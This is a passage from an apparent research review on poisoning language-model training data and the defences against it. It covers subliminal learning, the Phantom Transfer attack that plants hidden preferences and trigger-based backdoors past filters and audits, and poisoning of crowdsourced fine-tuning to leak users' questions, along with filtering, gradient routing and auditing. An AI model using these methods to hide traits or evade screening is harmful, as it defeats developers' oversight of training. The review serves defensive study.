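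The language studies have the opposite weakness. Their fragments did sit in unrelated pages, but nobody controlled their number, position or content. These studies also concern language learning, which can draw on millions of varied sentences, while a false claim about one medicine might appear in only a few dozen.

A direct test would be to train two models on the same planted passages, once as separate documents and once inside long harmless pages, and compare what they learned. There is some reason to expect a small difference, because developers already join short documents into long training sequences, so even a passage collected as its own document often follows text on another subject. But a marker usually separates joined documents, and without one, the model might tie a spliced passage more closely to the page around it. None of these experiments measured the size of this effect.

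## Can training data do harm when no single example looks harmful?

Researchers have changed models' preferences by training them on collections of examples that all look innocent. Each example pushes the model slightly in the same direction, and training adds up the pushes. Such a collection has no single passage that a reader would recognise as harmful, unlike a document with harmful text spliced into it, where a person could spot the passage even though a filter may miss it.

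Suppose a harmless word appears in 50% of clean examples and an attacker raises this to 51%. Finding the word in one example multiplies the odds that the example is poisoned by only 1.02, which is useless to a filter. But across 52,000 examples, the word would appear in about 520 more than expected, which is more than four times the usual random variation. The whole collection can therefore contain strong evidence of tampering even though no single example does. A developer could find this evidence by counting words, but the method requires a clean collection for comparison and a pattern as easy to count as a word.

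### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with the trait writes text, and the researchers fine-tune a "student" model on it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the student learned to prefer owls too. A filter that looks for harmful meaning would find none in a list of numbers.

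The effect could matter outside the laboratory because developers often train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation. Egan and colleagues give the example of a politically biased model that writes code or mathematics for its successors to train on. Its bias could pass to them without appearing anywhere in the text.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, and so starting from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that, for such a pair, a small enough training step on any text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues had shown reliable transfer only between models that shared a base model.

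Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. It also notes that results from OpenAI's models are harder to explain because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. *Beyond Owls* (2026), however, claims that learned skills and backdoors can also pass between models this way.

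In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the influence by tracing it to particular parts of the data. They taught each of three small open models a preference for three different animals, then used influence functions and other methods to estimate how much each token had contributed. Stopping the model from learning from particular tokens worked better than discarding whole examples, possibly because the signal sits in a few tokens scattered across many examples.

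In one model taught to prefer dogs, the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens had the same effect as the entire dataset. The scores were much less useful when the animal was an elephant, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Their methods also measured influence on a chosen animal, so a developer would have to know which preference to look for.

Egan and colleagues propose detecting a hidden trait by examining how training changes the model, since the text itself reveals so little. They fine-tune the same base model on several datasets from one teacher model and look for a change in the weights that all the datasets produce. The skills needed for different tasks vary, but the hidden trait should stay much the same. The method recovered animal preferences without being given the animals' names, but it requires several varied datasets from the same teacher.

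### Eleven defences against Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning requires a shared base model, which limits it as an attack because an outsider may not know which model a developer will train. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a related attack without this limit. It worked on models from different developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2.

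The fine-tuning data consisted of about 52,000 everyday requests with very short answers, and it appeared to teach a model only to be brief. In one example, the answer converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Its hidden purpose was to make the model favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, depending on the dataset. The researchers chose these targets arbitrarily. They asked each trained model 50 versions of a question such as "What is your favourite country?" and counted how often it named the target.

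The table shows averages over the four models and four targets.

| Defence | Answers that named the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Remove 10% of examples at random | 56% |
| Remove examples with words unusually common compared with ordinary data | 52% |
| The same, compared with a clean version of the dataset | 53% |
| Language-model judge that looks for suspicious themes | 53% |
| Language-model judge told the target and how the attack works | 48% |
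| Paraphrase every answer with another model | 36% |
| Train on clean data instead | 0.25% |

Random removal was a control and was not expected to work. It is unlikely to have strengthened the attack, so the rise from 51% to 56% is probably noise. Individual results varied even more, with OLMo 2 naming Stalin in 2% of answers with no defence and 35% after random removal. Most of the differences in the table are therefore too small to interpret. Only paraphrasing clearly weakened the attack, and about two-thirds of the effect remained.

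The fully informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. One flagged example was a list of things people forget to buy for a party, which included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. The less informed judge flagged at most 1.2% of the examples in any poisoned dataset, but 7.8% of those in a clean one. Both the word-frequency filter and the less informed judge did catch every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, where the trigger was a strange word.

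The researchers tried five more defences on GPT-4.1 mini alone. Four converted the examples into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looked for unusual groups or outliers. After these defences, the model still named the target in 30 to 82% of answers.

The fifth was a classifier trained on poisoned examples for the same four targets, which a real developer wouldn't have. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three still succeeded in 34 to 56% of answers. The classifier let through only 4,266 pro-UK examples, but these were enough to make the model name the UK 36% of the time. It had to sort examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, and was right only 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

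Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn during pretraining to associate subtle habits of wording with particular people, places or institutions. Different models could share these associations, which would explain why the attack doesn't need a common base model. But the researchers haven't identified the features responsible.

A commenter on an earlier post, *subliminal learning across models*, argued that such associations should be easier to detect than true subliminal signals, because a monitor built on a different model might also recognise them. The commenter guessed that a strong model asked to investigate a whole dataset would name the right target more than 20% of the time. This would be useful as a warning, but not for choosing which examples to remove.

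### How much poison the attack needed

Nearly all these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The simple backdoors, by contrast, took a near-constant number of documents to plant. A comment on *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggests that clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. That seems plausible when the poison instils a preference, because ordinary answers can contradict it.

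The attack's success also depended on the target. In a test with 30 public figures, training made the largest Gemma 3 model name the target more often by at least 10 percentage points for 11 of the figures. For seven others, including Pablo Picasso and Angela Merkel, the model named the target no more often than before. The attack therefore doesn't reliably make a model admire whomever the attacker chooses.

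Most of the planted traits were preferences. In another test, a small model trained on poisoned data claimed to be conscious in 56% of its answers, compared with 16% after clean training. None of the experiments taught a model dangerous knowledge, and it seems unlikely that a model could learn a detailed procedure from answers that never describe any part of it.

Lower scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were another sign of the training. GPT-4.1 mini scored 23 to 36% after training on the datasets used in the defence tests, compared with 56% after clean training on equally short answers. A company might notice such a large drop, but without a clean model for comparison, it could easily blame it on training for very short answers.

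Audits of the trained models sometimes worked. The researchers asked models trained to favour Reagan about their loyalties and favourite things, and had another model judge the answers. The judge found something wrong in every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. It often failed to identify what was wrong. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

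Direct questions were much less useful when the preference appeared only after a trigger. The researchers trained models on half poisoned and half clean data to favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. The judge found something wrong in 0 to 80% of evaluations, depending on the model, compared with 10% for a clean model, but it never identified the backdoor.

### Data contributed by strangers

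Some developers collect fine-tuning examples from the public by asking people to submit conversations or by saving their exchanges with a chatbot. An attacker can contribute to such a collection but usually controls only a small part of it. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attacker who wants the finished model to reveal questions that other people contributed.

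With 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of about 5,000, the researchers could recover 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.4%. The same number of poisoned examples worked about equally well in datasets of different sizes, so clean data offered much less protection than it did against Phantom Transfer.

The researchers then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried to filter out the poisoned ones. They used three programs that look for unusual text and applied each to the questions, the answers and the two together. As a tenth filter, they asked a language model to judge each example's quality and safety. Five of the ten filters found no poisoned examples, and the language model caught about 4%. The best filter caught 39%, but nearly two-thirds of the examples it flagged were clean.

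The researchers gave the programs one unrealistic advantage by setting them to flag 2% of the data, roughly the true share of poison. But none of the filters had a description of the attack. A judge with one might have done better, since the poisoned examples shared a purpose even though they read like ordinary exchanges about mathematics.

### What screening each item can and can't establish

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may screen the data they upload one example at a time. This can stop a customer from uploading weapon instructions, and it can catch a disguised attack that the company already understands. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two earlier attacks that encoded information in innocent-looking answers, and gave a judge a full description of each. The judge removed all 1,035 encoded examples in both cases and kept every clean one.

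A dataset may change a model in ways the company wouldn't accept even if every example passes a filter. Draganov and colleagues trained their GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so whatever checks OpenAI applied didn't prevent the training. Having people read the data might not help either, because the examples looked harmless to the researchers, although they didn't formally test human reviewers. A company therefore needs to know where a dataset came from, compare the whole dataset with others, and audit the trained model.

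These findings don't show that someone posting comments on the web could do the same to a pretraining corpus. Poison made up 40% of the mixed datasets described above. To reach that share of 4 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 32 billion 50-token comments to survive filtering, about ten times the number of documents in Olmo 3's final mix. A smaller share might have some effect, but these experiments don't show how small it could be. Subliminal learning in its original form is even less applicable to pretraining, because a developer normally starts with fresh random weights that no teacher shares.

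Text written by other models could bring pretraining closer to the conditions in these experiments. If a developer has one language model rewrite much of a corpus, that model's wording habits enter a large share of the training data, even if no attacker posts anything. Neither the subliminal-learning experiments nor the Phantom Transfer tests measured the effect of a hidden preference in a model used this way.

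## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Filters did badly against Phantom Transfer because the poisoned examples didn't look harmful. A passage about a dangerous subject gives a filter much more to detect. Two experiments show that filtering out such text before training reduces a model's knowledge of the subject. Neither experiment included deliberately hidden passages, so they show how well filters work when nobody is trying to evade them.

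### Filtering whole documents

The filter that EleutherAI built for *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. The first counts warning terms in each document and approves any document with fewer than two, which covered about 92% of the pretraining documents. To build the list of terms, a language model collected technical vocabulary from 15,231 papers on biology relevant to weapons. The researchers kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in a mixed set of biology papers. In the second stage, a small neural classifier called ModernBERT scores the remaining documents, reading long ones in chunks.

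Counting terms avoids the dilution that defeats an averaging filter, because harmless text can't lower the count. A document with two listed terms goes to the classifier whether it is 200 words long or 20,000. But a planted passage gets through if it contains only one listed term or describes the subject in everyday words. The classifier may also approve a document that the count has flagged. EleutherAI trained it on scientific papers, on versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and on labelled web pages. The researchers didn't test whether it could find dangerous passages spliced into unrelated pages.

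To measure the filter's effect, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in midtraining, and tested them on biology questions that serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a cloze test, which leaves the list of choices out of the prompt and compares the probability the model assigns to each one. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

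| Filter in main training | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list | Term list, then classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Term list, then classifier | Term list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Term list, then classifier | Term list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

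Filtering reduced the cloze scores to about the level of guessing. The models still scored better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, possibly because they had learned general tricks for such tests. Their general knowledge hardly changed, and the differences among the four filtered models are small enough to be due to chance.

The filter's main drawback was lost data. The term list alone removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. Adding the classifier cut the midtraining loss to 5.0%, even with a very cautious threshold that removed documents given about a 1% chance of being dangerous. When the researchers raised the threshold to 50%, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If the classifier was roughly right at that setting, about nine in ten of the documents that the term list alone removed were harmless.

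Computing was a much smaller expense. The full two-stage filter added 0.83% to the compute used to train the model. About 70% of that went on preparing the term list and training the classifier, both of which a developer could reuse. Running the filter over the corpus used the remaining 0.25% or so. The whole job took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least computation measured the density of dangerous names in a document, which an attacker could lower by adding harmless text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model instructed to flag dangerous content, performed best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but needed too much computation to run over a pretraining corpus. The researchers chose a much smaller model fine-tuned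 for the task, which scored 0.94.

The researchers also tried having Claude check what the small model flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data, even though the combination should have been more accurate. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which a language model wrote as answers, differed too much from real web pages. A classifier's score on artificial examples may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work as a filter, and spliced pages would differ even more from neat answers.

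With the small model alone, filtering lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, while the results for mathematics were noisy. Chen and colleagues scored each document as a whole, but they don't report how much text the classifier could read at once, what share of the data it removed or how much computing it used. The reading limit would matter most for splicing, since a classifier with a short limit might miss a passage near the end of a page.

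By the same calculation, EleutherAI's term list removed 42% of the advantage on multiple choice and all of it on the cloze test. This doesn't show that it's the better filter, because the two groups used different models and questions, and Anthropic's filter covered more subjects.

Filtering also has limits that better detection wouldn't change. EleutherAI's filtered models could still answer the biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what it hadn't learned. The researchers also trained models on false information about the subject, to make up for anything the filter had missed. This didn't clearly help and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still familiarised them with biology.

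### Scoring each token

Token-level filtering can remove a dangerous passage and keep the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford tested how much difference this makes, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could afford to train were too weak to show dangerous abilities. They wanted the models to learn as little medicine as possible while still learning related subjects such as biology.

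They first labelled every token in their text using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Language models described the features in words and picked out 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features far more strongly than average. They then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that every word of "insert the catheter" would count as medical.

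Running this tool over a whole corpus would have been far too expensive, so the researchers used its labels to train a smaller classifier. It reads text in both directions, because a word such as "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program, and the words that show which one is meant may come later in the sentence. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages. A document-level classifier built the same way reached 0.94, though labelling whole documents is easier.

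The researchers compared two ways of treating a flagged token. Masking leaves the token in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict it, while removal replaces the token with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model learn from the surrounding harmless words, but the model may also learn something about medicine from the flagged words. Removal prevents this but breaks up sentences.

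They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, then measured how well each one predicted medical articles. They expressed the result as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document-level filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

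A ratio this large can be misleading, because a model that has never seen medical words will predict them poorly whatever else it has learned. The researchers therefore also tested the largest models with questions. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On health questions that the models answered in their own words, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while document-level filtering had a weaker effect. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

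Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine. To see which method discarded more useful text, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters after removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the models kept more of their ability in biology when the filter removed individual tokens.

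The lost knowledge was also harder to restore after filtering than after RMU, an unlearning method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The researchers measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The largest model needed 1.5 times as much text after document-level filtering as after RMU, 3 times as much after masking and 13 times as much after removal.

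Removing knowledge from a model could in principle make it harder to control, since it might not recognise the questions it should refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the one trained with token removal refused twice as many of them as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with document-level filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

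### What label errors do to a token filter

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. To measure the effect of such errors, they flipped labels at random, so the filter kept some medical tokens and removed some harmless ones. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective when the rate was low, but further increases had less effect once it was high.

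A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, and then training a larger model to get more out of what remains. This worked in models of up to 521 million parameters, but the more aggressive filters also reduced performance on everything else. The approach needs plenty of compute and text, so it is unsuitable for many smaller companies and for models in most of the world's languages.

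Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made only slightly worse filters than those trained on token-level labels. A strong token classifier could learn from a weaker one's labels and outperform it, whereas a document-level classifier trained this way did worse than its teacher. This could help with dangerous subjects, where detailed labels may be scarce.

Token-level filtering has an advantage against splicing because it can remove only the planted passage. If the classifier detects a 100-token passage in a 2,000-token page, the filter can keep the other 1,900 tokens. It also loses less harmless text to false positives. If a filter discards a whole page whenever one segment is flagged, a 1% false-positive rate can remove up to 18% of clean twenty-segment pages, while a token filter with the same rate loses only 1% of the harmless text.

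However, the experiments don't show that the classifier would catch a spliced passage, because all the medical text was natural and nobody had worded or placed it to fool the classifier. The classifier also uses the surrounding text to interpret each token, so a long harmless page might weaken its response to a spliced passage, as happened with the chatbot classifiers in *LongGuard*.

Random errors are also a poor model of an attack. If a filter missed 11% of harmful tokens at random, about 11 tokens of a 100-token harmful passage would survive, scattered and mostly useless. An attacker would look for wording that the classifier misreads throughout, so that all 100 tokens survive. The filter's average error rate over the whole corpus would hardly change, so the developer would have no warning.

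Even natural text may get harder to filter as models improve. Rathi and Radford think the trend they found could reverse in models capable enough to learn from the few examples a filter misses. They also point out that their classifier detects medical knowledge, but some text that makes a model better at medicine may not mention the subject.

### Confining harmful knowledge to a removable part

A harmful passage that a filter misses trains the model like any other text. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to limit the damage by controlling where the model stores what it learns. Each training example produces a gradient, a set of small adjustments to the weights that would improve the model's predictions for that example. The developer sets aside a small part of the model, lets harmful examples adjust only that part, and deletes it after training.

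Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version that sorts training examples into three groups:

| Label | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Adjusts only the set-aside part |
| Clearly harmless | Trains the rest of the model, with the set-aside part switched off |
| Uncertain | Trains the whole model normally |

This method can tolerate some missed harmful examples because models tend to store new knowledge where they already store related knowledge. Once the set-aside part of the model has learned about a harmful subject, training on unlabelled text about that subject mostly adjusts the same part. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the size of the adjustments in each part.

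In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on short stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the harmful knowledge. For gradient routing, they set aside about 3% of each layer for Spanish. They then varied the share of Spanish stories that the labels missed. With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few stories got through. It improved much more slowly with gradient routing, and the model knew less Spanish than the filtered model at every error rate above zero, but its English was also worse.

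In a larger test, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep biology knowledge out of a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared gradient routing with two filters, one that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, gradient routing left less biology knowledge in the model than either filter did. But it needed 6% more compute to reach the same general performance, about seven times the extra compute that EleutherAI used for filtering.

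The researchers then retrained each model on biology until it matched an unfiltered one. The routed model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens, while the more loosely filtered model needed 85 million and the RMU model only 13 million. Gradient routing therefore didn't make the knowledge harder to restore than strict filtering did, although it struck a better balance between removing biology and keeping related subjects.

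Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, reports results from the original method that support the same conclusion. The aim was to make a model forget stories about forests and trees. With half of those stories labelled, routing raised the model's prediction error on them by about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for filtering. With only a quarter labelled, both methods were less effective, but routing still raised the error more, by about 0.25 compared with 0.15.

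Nardo also argues that routing would give developers more choice about what to release. With filtering, a developer who wants to control access to four dangerous subjects separately would have to train 2^4 = 16 models to cover every combination. With routing, the developer could train one model with four removable parts and delete different parts for different customers. A pharmaceutical researcher might get a version that keeps its knowledge of biology.

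This depends on the harmful knowledge staying where the developer wants it. Nardo acknowledges that if the set-aside part is too small, some of the knowledge will end up elsewhere. A commenter on the essay objected that learning could also leak backwards through the set-aside part into earlier layers, and estimated a chance of about 63% that the model would still learn the harmful behaviour to a significant degree. The version that Shilov and colleagues tested blocks this route for text labelled harmful, which can adjust only the set-aside part of each layer. What the model learns from unlabelled text can still leak. In their tests, this leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but results from such small models are weak evidence about a model with hundreds of billions.

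If a dangerous passage is spliced into a recipe page, a classifier that scores whole documents might confidently label the page harmless. The method would then switch off the set-aside part of the model and train the rest on the page, putting the harmful knowledge where the developer can't delete it. The experiment with Spanish stories didn't test this, because every missed story went into the uncertain group. A developer could reduce the risk by labelling fewer documents clearly harmless. Shilov and colleagues gave that label to only a quarter of the English stories.

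### Checks that don't depend on the subject

None of these methods would stop the comment about Citroen under a recipe, because cars aren't a dangerous subject. Researchers have suggested several checks that might stop it, or that would catch other fluent falsehoods, but most are untested.

| Check | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove comments during text extraction, or filter them separately | Proposed only | Lost discussion, and extra rules for each comment system |
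| Give less weight to pages with open comment forms | Proposed only | Bias against small sites and languages with little text |
| Compare copies of a page from different crawls | Proposed only | Processing old crawls, and suspicion of active sites |
| Block disclosed poisoning sites | Coverage measured, effect on models untested | Constant upkeep |
| Check that code refers to real software | Tested, with poor results | More real code lost than faulty code |
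| Run code and verify facts | Proposed, with one discouraging test of automatic labelling | Heavy computing, and bias towards well-documented subjects |
| Audit the trained model | Tested on fine-tuned models, with mixed results | False alarms, and possible retraining |

Graf and colleagues propose the three checks at the top of the table. If text extraction separated comments from a page's own content, a developer could drop all comments or apply stricter quality rules to them. This would catch fluent claims about brands, roughly two-thirds of which survived when a language model rewrote the page.

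Dropping comments would affect few pages, since only 3.4% of those in the study had a comment system. A small set of rules would cover most of these, because they ran on WordPress. Much more would be lost on pages where visitors supply the valuable part, such as a help page whose answer appears in a reply. Dropping comments also wouldn't remove harmful content from the main text, such as a false sentence added to a Wikipedia article.

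Source weighting would affect fewer pages. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, so a rule aimed at these would affect less than 1% of all pages. But many are probably small blogs whose owners have no time to moderate, and the rule would penalise the whole page, including the owner's writing.

The text lost to this defence could matter more in a language with little text online, where a few sites may supply much of the good material. Attackers could saturate such a language's training data more easily, so its speakers would also benefit most from the defence.

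Comparing crawls would show when a passage appeared. If a recipe page stayed the same for five years and then gained a paragraph about cars, a developer could flag the addition. Common Crawl's old snapshots are public, and Olmo 3's developers started with 104 of them, so much of the history already exists. The developer would still have to match versions of billions of pages, and a new page would have no earlier version. Active discussion pages also change constantly for innocent reasons, so a recent change would be a better reason for a closer look than for automatic removal. A patient attacker could also wait until the passage no longer looked new.

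Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post and using moderation tools that spot repetitive comments. If these measures halved the share of pages that accept an attacker's comment, placing 250 poisoned pages would take about 380,000 attempts instead of 190,000. The burden would fall on real visitors and moderators, and a developer can't make a site adopt them.

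### Lists of poisoning sites

People who run tarpits and poisoning services sometimes disclose the addresses online. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use these disclosures as a warning that doesn't depend on the text. Blocking an address takes almost no compute, and some developers already block known propaganda sites this way.

Zhang and colleagues' search shows how incomplete such a list could be. They collected 173 candidate addresses from Reddit, but most were something else, such as news links or code repositories. Reddit users had disclosed only eight as sources of generated text or code, and Common Crawl had saved such output from three of those. A list based on the disclosures would have caught only about 11% of the tarpit and poison documents the researchers found in Common Crawl, because the rest came from two undisclosed sites run by Iocaine's developer. Blocking all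 173 addresses would also have removed harmless sites.

Poison Fountain creates another difficulty because other websites can forward its output to crawlers. The faulty text then appears under the address of an ordinary site whose involvement may be undisclosed.

Nardo suggests a more cooperative kind of list, in which people who write dangerous documents for legitimate reasons put a standard marker for each subject in their documents. A filter could find the markers with a simple text search. Some safety researchers already mark test material this way to keep it out of training data. An attacker would leave the marker out, so the method only helps filter documents from honest authors.

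### Testing code and facts

Zhang and colleagues ran some simple checks on Poison Fountain's faulty code, and it did slightly better than real code. Only 3.0% of the faulty files tried to load software that the check couldn't find, compared with 10.0% of files in The Stack, a large collection of real code. Almost all the faulty code also had valid syntax. A filter based on either check would probably remove more good code than bad, even though code seems easier to check than prose because a program can test whether it works.

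Most of the errors were in what the code did. In the manual review, 58% of the code files misused a real software function and 57% contained broken logic. To find these errors automatically, developers would have to run the code and know what it was supposed to do. Many files in a training corpus are fragments of larger projects and won't run alone, so a strict test would discard a lot of useful code. Developers would also need to run the code in isolation, in case some of it is malicious.

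Language models might be able to judge the content without running anything. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human annotators and measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The annotators scored 0.92 with one another, but the models scored only 0.16 to 0.57 against the human labels. The researchers decided not to rely on the models, even for a sample of a few hundred documents. These results don't rule out a better checker, but they give little reason to trust a cheap one with billions of pages.

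Checking facts in prose is harder still. A checker can look up whether a baseball team exists, but it can't verify a claim about a village council that no reliable source has covered. If the filter removed everything it couldn't confirm, it would skew the training data towards subjects and languages with good reference works. If it removed only claims it could disprove, it would let through false claims in data voids, where there is too little reliable information to correct them.

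### Auditing the trained model

A developer can also audit a trained model for the effects of poisoned data. The audits in the Phantom Transfer study could detect that something was wrong with a poisoned model, but they raised false alarms and never identified a preference that depended on a trigger. An audit also happens after the developer has paid for training, and a positive result may not show which documents to remove before retraining.

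Gradient routing could make some audits more informative. Nardo proposes weakening the part of the model set aside for a chosen subject in steps, such as 25%, 50% and 75%, and watching how the model's answers change. The original experiments controlled a model's output about California in a similar way. If an answer changed sharply, the developer would know that the model had been drawing on its knowledge of that subject. But the developer has to choose the subject before training, so this method couldn't reveal a preference for a car maker that nobody had thought to look for.
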